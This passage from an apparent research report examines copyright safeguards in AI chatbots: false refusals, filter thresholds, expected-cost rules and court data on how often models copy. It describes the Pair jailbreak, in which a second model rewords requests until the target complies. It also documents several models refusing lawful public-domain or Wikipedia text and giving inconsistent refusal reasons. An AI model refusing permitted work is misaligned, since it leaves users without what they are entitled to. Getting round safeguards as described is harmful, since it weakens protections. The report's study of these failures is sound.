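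Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral copied about the same amount from the public-domain books, with their longest copied runs averaging between three and four words. Haiku's low figure was at least partly due to refusals. Liu, Sun and colleagues tried an automated jailbreak called Pair, in which a second model keeps rewording the request until the target complies. Haiku's refusal rate for direct requests for public-domain books fell from 100% to 15%, and its average longest run rose from about 3 words to 39, which shows that it had memorised some of them. Mistral had probably not memorised these books, since it copied little even though it hardly ever refused.

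Liu, Sun and colleagues say that SHIELD causes no further overprotection, based on a case study with five commercial models. Adding SHIELD changed none of the results for public-domain texts. But its detector searched a database that contained only protected books and lyrics, so it had no public-domain work to find and the safeguard never switched on. The study shows that SHIELD leaves a request alone when it finds no match, but not what happens when the detector finds *Frankenstein* and the web search wrongly reports that the book is in copyright. To test that, an evaluator would have to put public-domain works in the database and count how many the status check clears.

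### Newer models

There is less evidence on recent models, and none of the studies below repeats Mueller and colleagues' comparison of matched books. Together, these studies suggest that models now discuss copyrighted books freely but still sometimes refuse harmless requests for text.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* reports a test from the summer of 2025 in which GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek were asked to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the requests and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. Some of the refusals cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licence lets anyone reproduce its text with attribution. The paper doesn't give a separate rate for copyright refusals.

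The reasons models give for refusing are also unreliable. GPT-4.1 cited length in 70% of its refusals. It declined one page as too long, yet it repeated longer pages more than 380 times. Models can also respond differently to the same page. GPT-4.1 had not refused the page on anti-abortion movements in the regular checks, but when the researchers repeated the request 100 times, it refused 75 times. An evaluator should therefore send each request several times and repeat the whole set after every model update.

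The best recent evidence on refusals involving user-supplied text is Xu and colleagues' December 2025 test of vision-language models. GPT-4o refused 95% of requests to translate the text in a picture, while none of the other 11 models refused more than 14%. Xu and colleagues count refusals to translate or paraphrase as correct. But someone who photographs a page of a foreign newspaper to read it is unlikely to harm the publisher, so a high score on this benchmark may partly reflect false refusals.

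In its developers' tests, the CopyGuard safeguard caused no false refusals in 80 interactions per set with material that was not in copyright, and none when users asked for a summary, a comment, the author's name or background information about protected works. These results are encouraging, but 80 is a small sample. If the true false-refusal rate were 3.7%, a sample of 80 would still contain no false refusals about one time in twenty. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs about 300 requests without a refusal.

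*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested how well 15 models judge their own confidence, using 200 multiple-choice questions. Fifty asked for a single word from a well-known text, such as the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*. Some models declined to answer because the book was in copyright, even though they only had to reply with a letter from A to D and a probability.

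The table shows how many of 600 responses contained no usable answer, whether because of a copyright refusal or for another reason. Most of these failures were on word questions, and most of the failures on word questions were copyright refusals.

| Model | Responses without a usable answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 112 (18.7%) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 73 (12.2%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39 (6.5%) |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 23 (3.8%) |
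| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 (1.5%) |
| Six Claude models and two Gemini 3.1 models | 0 |

Each model received all 50 word questions three times. If more than half of GPT-5 Nano's failures were on those questions, it failed to answer between 37% and 75% of them. The Claude models and Gemini 3.1 answered every time and gave a low probability when they were unsure. A user could in theory rebuild a chapter by asking for one word at a time, but a system could detect long runs of such requests instead of refusing the first.

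Models rarely refuse requests to discuss books. In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) asked six models 17 questions about each of 400 books, half of which people had tried to remove from American schools and libraries. The models refused 30 of 40,800 requests, or 0.07%. The study was about sensitive content rather than copyright, but many of the books are recent enough to be in copyright.

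Refusals also seem to be rare when models work as agents. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) reports that 11 models completed more than 98% of their tasks. It measured how often they violated copyright while doing them, so it doesn't show how they would respond to a request for a public-domain poem. Developers have released newer models since these studies, so a deployer has to run its own test on the model it uses.

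### Quotes that are mostly a name

A filter that checks the answer can also produce false refusals. Zhang and colleagues' system, BloomScrub, sometimes declines because a long official name remains after every rewrite. One CNN article mentions "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints", which is 62 characters long. With a limit of 50 characters, the system would have to withhold any answer that gives this name in full, even though CNN has no claim to the name.

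To find out how common this is, Zhang and colleagues ran a program that recognises names on the quotes of at least 50 characters that remained after rewriting, and counted those that contained a name of at least 30 characters. The share with such a name was much higher after rewriting than with no safeguard or with the other methods they tested. They conclude that BloomScrub had rewritten most of the quotes it could, and that a notable portion of the rest were hard to rewrite.

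A quote that contains a long name may also contain copied prose, so not all of these quotes are harmless. But almost none of the remaining quotes were longer than 100 characters. A 60-character quote with a 30-character name has room for only about five other words, and withholding a whole answer because of five ordinary words does not protect the newspaper.

On CNN articles, 5.6% of the rewritten answers still contained a quote of more than 50 characters. If the quote was just a harmless name in a quarter of these answers, the system would wrongly withhold 14 answers per thousand. The quarter is only an illustration, since the paper charts the real shares without stating them. Zhang and colleagues call overprotection "minor in practice" because the average quality scores barely fell. This is weak evidence, because those averages can stay high even if every refusal is a mistake.

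The alternatives can be worse for names. MemFree would force the model to change the church's name partway through, and a reader might then think the article was about a different church.

### Ways to avoid needless refusals

The simplest way to avoid refusals triggered by long names is to rewrite the output when a match reaches 50 characters but decline only when it reaches 100. This would have prevented nearly all the refusals in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. It would also let through some real copying between the two limits, which is probably acceptable for news but not for lyrics.

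A more precise method leaves names out of the count. Suppose an answer shares this phrase with an article: "members of the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints in Texas". The phrase has 82 characters, but only 24 of them are outside the church's name, so the system could release it.

The filter should add up all the copied characters outside the name. If it treated the name as a break between two quotes, a copied passage of 140 characters with a 50-character name in the middle would count as two harmless quotes of 45 characters each, even though the answer had copied 90 characters of the reporter's prose. Exempting only the names on a fixed list of organisations, laws and treaties is also safer than using a program to recognise names, because the program might mistake a line of a poem for a title. With a fixed list, the deployer could still guarantee that no answer copies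 a passage with more than a set number of characters outside the listed names.

A context-dependent threshold, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, would help most with quotations for criticism. A system could allow a longer quote if the answer names the source and surrounds the quote with enough new text. A program can measure the amount of new text, but a person or another model would have to judge whether it really discusses the quote, as European law requires. The system should decide based on the answer it has written, since any user can claim to be writing a review.

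A copyright status check should also be able to prevent refusals when a work is in the public domain. SHIELD passes requests for these works to the model unchanged, so Claude 3 Haiku still refused 75% of the public-domain books with SHIELD in place. Adding a note that the work is free to copy might help, since models tend to believe a note that a work is not free to copy, even when it is false. Liu, Sun and colleagues suggest that a system could use Pair to jailbreak its own model for public-domain requests. That seems risky, because a prompt written to bypass one safeguard may weaken others. It would be simpler to fetch the text from a library such as Project Gutenberg and show it to the user, and the text would be more accurate than the model's memory.

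When the system can't determine whether a refusal is justified, it can reduce the harm of a mistaken one by offering an alternative. In a small check of GPT-4 and Llama 2, Mueller and colleagues found that about 10.5% of responses about protected books combined a refusal with a summary or similar answer, which they considered reasonable. A summary is a poor substitute for someone who wants to read a poem aloud, so a link is more useful. If the poem is in the public domain, a link to a free library gives the user the full text. If it is in copyright, a link to the publisher or a licensed site still helps.

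Users will also notice mistakes that the evaluator didn't think to test. A deployer can let them report refusals, have someone check the work's copyright status, and add each confirmed mistake to the test set. Running the whole set before releasing an update would catch a change like the one in November 2023, when GPT-3.5 stopped reciting most of the public-domain text it had recited five months earlier.

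## Weighing the refusal cost against the reduction in risk

Declining is worthwhile when the expected loss from answering is greater than the loss from not answering. C. K. Chow published the standard version of this rule in 1970 for classifiers, programs that sort items, such as scanned letters of the alphabet, into categories.

Suppose a wrong classification costs 1, a correct one costs nothing, and rejecting an item costs c. If the likeliest category has probability p, classifying the item has an expected cost of 1 − p. The classifier should therefore reject the item when

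1 − p ≥ c

With a refusal cost of c = 0.2, a model should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. Whether the probability is 88% or 96% doesn't change the decision, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. A deployer can also use a rough estimate if it is clearly above or below 80%.

The version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost of rejecting vary from item to item. That suits a chatbot, because refusing someone who needs a contract clause does more harm than refusing someone who is curious about a song.

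### Answer, rewrite or decline

When a copyright filter finds a match, the system can release the answer, rewrite it or decline. The expected losses are:

release: q × s × D

rewrite: q′ × s × D + w

decline: V

Here q is the chance that the flagged passage infringes copyright, and q′ is the same chance after rewriting. The chance that an infringing passage leads to a successful claim is s, and D is the damages. The term w covers the drawbacks of rewriting, including computing time and any loss of quality. V is the value the user loses by getting no answer, minus the value of any link that comes with the refusal. The system should choose the option with the smallest loss.

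The probabilities and costs in the table are illustrative. The chance of infringement is 0.5, or 0.02 after rewriting, and the chance of a claim is 1 in 10,000. Rewriting costs 1.2 cents, and a refusal costs the user 10 cents. The damages are the American statutory minimum and the ordinary maximum for one work.

| Option | Expected loss, damages of $750 | Expected loss, damages of $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
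| Release the answer unchanged | 3.75 cents | $1.50 |
| Rewrite it | 1.35 cents | 7.2 cents |
| Decline | 10 cents | 10 cents |

Rewriting the answer is the best choice whether the damages would be $750 or $30,000. If rewriting fails, the system should release the original answer if the damages would be $750 and decline if they would be $30,000.

The deployer should also include legal fees, multiplied by the chance of any claim, not just a successful one. Even a claim over a lawful quotation costs money to defend.

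### The chance of a claim

The chance of a claim usually determines the result because it is the hardest input to estimate. A lawyer might put the chance of infringement anywhere from 5% to 95%, a factor of about 20, and ordinary statutory damages vary by a factor of 40. But the chance of a claim could be anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million, a factor of 10,000, and a deployer has little evidence for narrowing that range.

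With the other inputs unchanged, the expected loss from releasing the answer equals the 10-cent cost of declining when the chance of a claim is 1 in 150,000 and damages are $30,000, or when the chance is 1 in 3,750 and damages are $750.

A rough check suggests that a 1 in 10,000 chance of each copy leading to a claim is at least possible. In a July motion, the publishers suing OpenAI say that the company compressed tens of billions of ChatGPT conversations into a form nobody could search (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI's expert found 24 copies in 20 million conversations. At that rate, 10 billion conversations would contain about 12,000 copies, which would produce about one claim at 1 in 10,000.

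A publisher typically sues over the whole product and then searches for as many copied works as it can find, so the chance that any one copy leads to a claim depends partly on how the system handles other users' requests.

Errors in these estimates can undermine the method. Chow assumed that the probabilities were known, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that they rarely are. It cites Fumera and colleagues, who showed that the rule performs badly when the estimates contain large errors and proposed a separate threshold for each category. A deployer could similarly set separate limits for lyrics, news and code.

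### Repeat copies and the number of works

Because American courts award statutory damages per work, a second copy of the same article can cost less than the first. If a publisher sues over the whole product and finds two copies in the chatbot's logs, the first adds $1.50 to the expected cost and the second adds little or nothing.

This discount nearly disappears if each copy has a separate chance of provoking a claim. Two copies then have an expected cost of almost $3.00, because it is very unlikely that both will provoke one. The discount can also reverse after a complaint, since a court may see continued copying as wilful and award up to $150,000.

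The parties in the news case also disagree about what counts as one work. The publishers want damages for each article rather than each newspaper issue, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. *The New York Times* alone is suing over 6,030,928 articles published between 1928 and 2024. At $750 per article, damages would total about $4.5 billion, compared with about $27 million at $750 per daily issue.

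Those claims are mostly about training, but whether damages run per issue or per article also affects how much a model's output could cost in damages. If they run per issue, copying a second article from the same day's paper adds no more to the damages than copying the first one again. According to PayAuthors, OpenAI disputes both damages per article and the registration of millions of articles, and the court had not ruled by late October 2026.

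### What a lower threshold adds

To compare two thresholds, a deployer should look only at the extra refusals that the stricter one causes. A 100-character threshold would cause hardly any. After Zhang and colleagues rewrote the answers, at most one in a thousand still contained a quote that long, so declining to give those answers would have barely reduced usefulness and prevented almost no copying. The deployer would mainly gain a guarantee that no answer contains a quote of that length.

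Declining to answer whenever a quote exceeded 50 characters would have withheld 109 of every thousand *Times* answers and 56 of every thousand CNN answers. If each refusal costs a user 10 cents, the cost per thousand answers is $10.90 for the *Times* and $5.60 for CNN. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much copyright risk the quotes between 50 and 100 characters carry.

Many of the leftover quotes look harmless, and Zhang and colleagues consider many of them low risk. They print ten from each set of articles. One *Times* quote, "Chris Christie of New Jersey, who briefly led the Trump transition team", appears twice, and another is a list of song titles. The CNN quotes include the names of two government health agencies and the names and ages of three men. Other leftover quotes contain ordinary prose, such as a question about whether healthy people should wear masks outdoors.

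If an infringing quote has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a claim and damages are $30,000, declining these answers is worthwhile only if more than 3.3% of the quotes infringe. At $3,000, roughly the price per work in Anthropic's settlement with book authors, more than a third would have to infringe. At $750, declining is never worthwhile, because even a quote that is certain to infringe has an expected cost of 7.5 cents, less than the roughly 10-cent cost of declining.

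A high infringement rate is unlikely because some of the text that matches existing writing is just common phrases. Aerni and colleagues found that 50-character matches with web text included both rare memorised passages and stock phrases. They also asked models to write news articles about events before and after their training data ended. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events, so memorisation contributed, but much of the overlap was probably ordinary news language.

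Declining at 50 characters is therefore hard to justify for news unless the deployer expects high damages or frequent claims. It is easier to justify for lyrics, because 50 characters can be a whole line of a song.

### Risk and coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve extends this comparison to every threshold. The evaluator varies the threshold and plots coverage against risk, which is usually the share of released answers that are bad.

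The table gives an invented example for 100,000 answers after rewriting. In the example, each infringing answer carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of paying $30,000, so its expected cost is $3.

| Decline if a quote exceeds | Answers withheld | Coverage | Infringing answers released | Loss avoided per extra refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 | 100% | 40 | – |
| 200 characters | 30 | 99.97% | 14 | $2.60 |
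| 100 characters | 100 | 99.9% | 6 | 34 cents |
| 50 characters | 1,000 | 99% | 2 | 1.3 cents |

If a refusal costs the user 10 cents, the deployer should lower the limit no further than 100 characters. Lowering it to 50 adds 900 refusals and prevents only four more infringing answers. The average benefit across all 1,000 refusals is 11.4 cents, so a deployer who looked only at the average would wrongly choose the 50-character limit.

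In their work on Anchored Decoding, a method of steering a model's wording, He and colleagues plot a similar curve. They vary how far the wording may depart from the safe model's and plot copying against text quality. A deployer could put refusal and Anchored Decoding on one graph by testing both on the same requests and counting each refusal as an answer of no value.

Calibration gives the chosen threshold a statistical guarantee. Most of the abstention methods Wen and colleagues survey calibrate the model's confidence that its answer is right. A copyright system can instead calibrate the length of the longest quote, using answers that people have labelled as infringing or not.

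One way to do this is conformal risk control. The deployer labels n past answers and picks the loosest threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where k is the number of infringing answers that the threshold would have released, and α is the highest acceptable rate. On average, the system will then release an infringing answer to no more than a share α of future requests. With 9,999 labelled answers and a maximum rate of 0.1%, the threshold may let through at most nine of the infringing ones.

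Using labelled answers to set a refusal threshold works poorly for very rare events. To guarantee an infringement rate of at most one in a million, the deployer would need at least 999,999 labelled answers and a threshold that released no infringing ones. The guarantee also assumes that future requests resemble past ones, which is false if a publisher's investigator starts testing the system. BloomScrub's guarantee doesn't depend on who is asking, but it covers only exact quotes from indexed works.

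### How often copying happens in ordinary use

The best evidence on copying in real use comes from court filings in the cases against OpenAI and Microsoft. In the news publishers' case, OpenAI says in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the publishers' own experts found copying to be at least as rare as OpenAI's expert did. In the case brought by book authors, OpenAI (2026) reports 14 copies in 20 million conversations, while the plaintiffs found 31 in a larger sample. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports Microsoft's figures for its Copilot chatbot in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*.

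| Conversations | What counted as a match | Matches | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million from ChatGPT | Verbatim news text | 24 | 1.2 |
| 20 million from ChatGPT | Verbatim or nearly verbatim text from 212 books | 14 | 0.7 |
| 108 million from ChatGPT | Text from the authors' books | 31 | 0.3 |
| 8.2 million from Copilot | At least 30 words of a book | 24 | 2.9 |
| 8.2 million from Copilot | At least 16 words of news content | 59,545 | about 7,300 |

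The rate for news is about 6,000 times higher in the Copilot sample than in the ChatGPT sample, partly because Microsoft's sample contains only conversations that mention the publishers' websites. The Copilot count also concerns articles that the system used to ground its answers, so it mostly reflects search rather than memory. It includes matches as short as 16 consecutive words, or about 95 characters. A deployer with a search tool should therefore not rely on the ChatGPT figure.

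The ChatGPT matches were mostly short as well. OpenAI says the longest news passages had 29 and 43 words. Twelve of the 14 book passages had 32 words or fewer, and the other two had 67 and 122.

News Plaintiffs argue that the ChatGPT sample understates copying. They say that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations, replaced more than a million selected for the sample because it had deleted them, and replaced another 731,402 after a processing error. They also say the sample contains too few conversations that used web search. They asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, and the motion was still pending in September. In an earlier filing, OpenAI (2025) gave a higher figure, saying the publishers had conceded that 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations might show copying. That would be 200 to 1,200 conversations.

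Another problem with using these figures to decide whether a safeguard is worthwhile is that the 24 copies are only the ones that got past OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI trained its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text and says it also screened their outputs with a Bloom filter, the same kind of index that BloomScrub uses. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many copies the safeguards stopped, or how many lawful answers they blocked. The book case also concerns older models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini.

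Public collections of conversations are only a partial substitute. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) warns that WildChat, probably the best of them, does not represent ChatGPT's users as a whole and contains many heavy users.

The chance that a flagged answer infringes depends on the base rate of infringement. Suppose 1.2 answers in a million infringe and a filter catches all of them but flags one lawful answer in a thousand. Only about 0.12% of the flagged answers would then infringe. Even with damages of $30,000, the expected loss from releasing a flagged answer would be about 0.4 cents instead of $1.50. The 50% chance of infringement in the earlier example is reasonable only for a filter that rarely flags lawful text.

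### A price for each copy or a maximum

The formula so far assigns a dollar cost to each infringing copy. The best argument for doing this is that a limit chosen without regard to cost can cost far more than it saves. If a filter declines one answer in a thousand to prevent one infringing copy in a million, it declines 1,000 answers for each copy it prevents. If each refusal costs the user 10 cents, users lose $100 to spare the deployer an expected loss of $3. Copyright law doesn't require this much caution either, since the court in the Google Books case accepted that users would see some protected text.

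Zhang and colleagues favour a maximum, because a single serious infringement could bring a lawsuit or badly damage the company's reputation. On this view, a deployer should first set the length of the longest passage it will release, then choose the method that meets this limit with the fewest refusals.

The strongest reason to accept this view is that the harm from a lawsuit doesn't rise steadily with the number of copies. News Plaintiffs count at least 14 motions, 11 hearings and six court-ordered settlement conferences over evidence alone in their dispute with OpenAI. A court could also order a company to destroy a model, and a record of serious copying could weaken its fair-use defence for training. These losses are hard to express as a price per copy. Constantin (2026) also notes in *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books* that EU law does not test how often a system copies,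 so a low average may be no defence in Europe.

Investigators can also find far more copying than ordinary users do. In the news case, the publishers' experts sent more than 250 million prompts, some of them to models and settings that the public could not use. According to OpenAI, they recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works they tested, and on average less than 4.4% of each of those works. OpenAI presents these figures as low, but if the experts tested nearly all of the 10.8 million works in the case, 2.6% would be about 280,000 works, for which the minimum award is $210 million. The parties dispute whether outputs extracted by a plaintiff's own expert should count as infringement.

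The weakness of the maximum is that the deployer still has to weigh refusals against risk to choose it, even if only once. A limit of 20 characters would be safer than one of 100, and the only reason to reject the lower limit is that it would cause too many refusals.

For news, setting a fixed maximum and weighing lost usefulness against reduced risk lead to nearly the same filter. After rewriting, declining above 100 characters reduces usefulness so little that a deployer can adopt that limit as a fixed maximum without a precise estimate of the risk. Between 50 and 100 characters, refusals are common and the danger is doubtful, so weighing the two works better.

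A deployer can limit refusals as well. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a model by Pietraszek that minimises the cost of errors while keeping the overall refusal rate below a fixed value. If no threshold meets both the copying limit and the refusal limit, the deployer needs a better rewriting model.

### Losses that the deployer does not pay

A company that considers only its own finances will probably underestimate the harm a refusal does. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and sends 400 requests, each request brings in 5 cents, and one refusal rarely makes anyone cancel. The user may lose much more. For example, a blind reader who wants a chatbot to read a page aloud may have no convenient alternative.

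The same company will undervalue some authors' losses. It pays an author only if the author finds the copy and can afford to sue. An American author who didn't register a book in time generally can't claim statutory damages, so the formula gives that book almost no protection, however much the copying hurts its sales. These two errors don't cancel out, because they affect different people.

A fairer calculation would count what the user gains and what the author loses. Suppose half the people who read a copied news article would otherwise have visited the newspaper's site, and each visit is worth 2 cents. The copy costs the newspaper an average of 1 cent per reader. Now suppose one in 20 people who read a copied chapter would otherwise have bought the novel for $15. That copy costs the author, publisher and bookseller a combined average of 75 cents per reader. These figures are invented,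 but they suggest that a deployer should be much more careful with novels than with old news stories.

The evidence on actual losses is disputed. OpenAI's economist found that ChatGPT use had no effect on how often people visited the publishers' websites. PPC Land reports that the publishers cite Microsoft's records, which show that people clicked through to the publishers' sites less often from Copilot than from ordinary Bing search. The figures are redacted in the public version. An accurate paraphrase could cause the same loss of visits as a copy, so a filter for long quotes would do little to prevent that loss.

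Users and authors also aren't simply on opposite sides in court. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) lists the groups that OpenAI has publicised as supporters of fair use in training, including library associations, the American Council of the Blind and Authors Alliance. OpenAI's list leaves out the Wikimedia Foundation, which asked to file a brief supporting neither party. Wikimedia thinks training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. If a court agrees, a deployer should assume that text from a search tool is more likely to infringe.

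### Choosing and revising the threshold

A deployer could put these pieces together as follows.

1. Run the filter on real conversations for a few weeks without letting it change any answers. Record every match of at least 50 characters, its length, the type of work, whether the text came from a search tool, and whether rewriting would remove it. To be 95% confident that copying is rarer than one in a million, the deployer needs about three million conversations without a copy.

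2. Have people with legal training label a sample of the matches from each length range and type of work. This gives an estimate of how many infringe. Keep the sample separate from deliberate attempts to extract text, which measure a different risk.

3. Fix a maximum length that the system will never release, such as 100 characters for news, with lower limits for lyrics and short works.

4. Rewrite answers with shorter matches. If a match remains, decline only if the expected loss is greater than the value of the answer to the user. Repeat the calculation with the chance of a claim ten times higher and ten times lower. If the result changes, have a person decide the policy for that type of work instead of relying on the formula.

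5. Set a limit on refusals and test the system on requests that it should answer, including public-domain texts. If it declines too many, improve the index or the rewriting before raising the maximum length. OpenAI says it filled its filter's index with passages that its tests had found models were more likely to reproduce, which should also reduce needless matches.

6. Repeat the measurements after a new model, search tool, licence or relevant court ruling, and at least every few months. Lower the limit for a type of work if reviewers find that many of the released matches infringe. Raise it if nearly all the withheld answers were lawful. When an owner complains about a particular work, add that work to the index at once instead of making the whole system stricter.

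7. Keep a record of each threshold, the evidence for it and the answers it withheld, with users' personal details removed. The dispute over OpenAI's deleted conversations shows that missing logs can become a legal problem of their own. Once a lawsuit is likely, the deployer should get legal advice before deleting any more.
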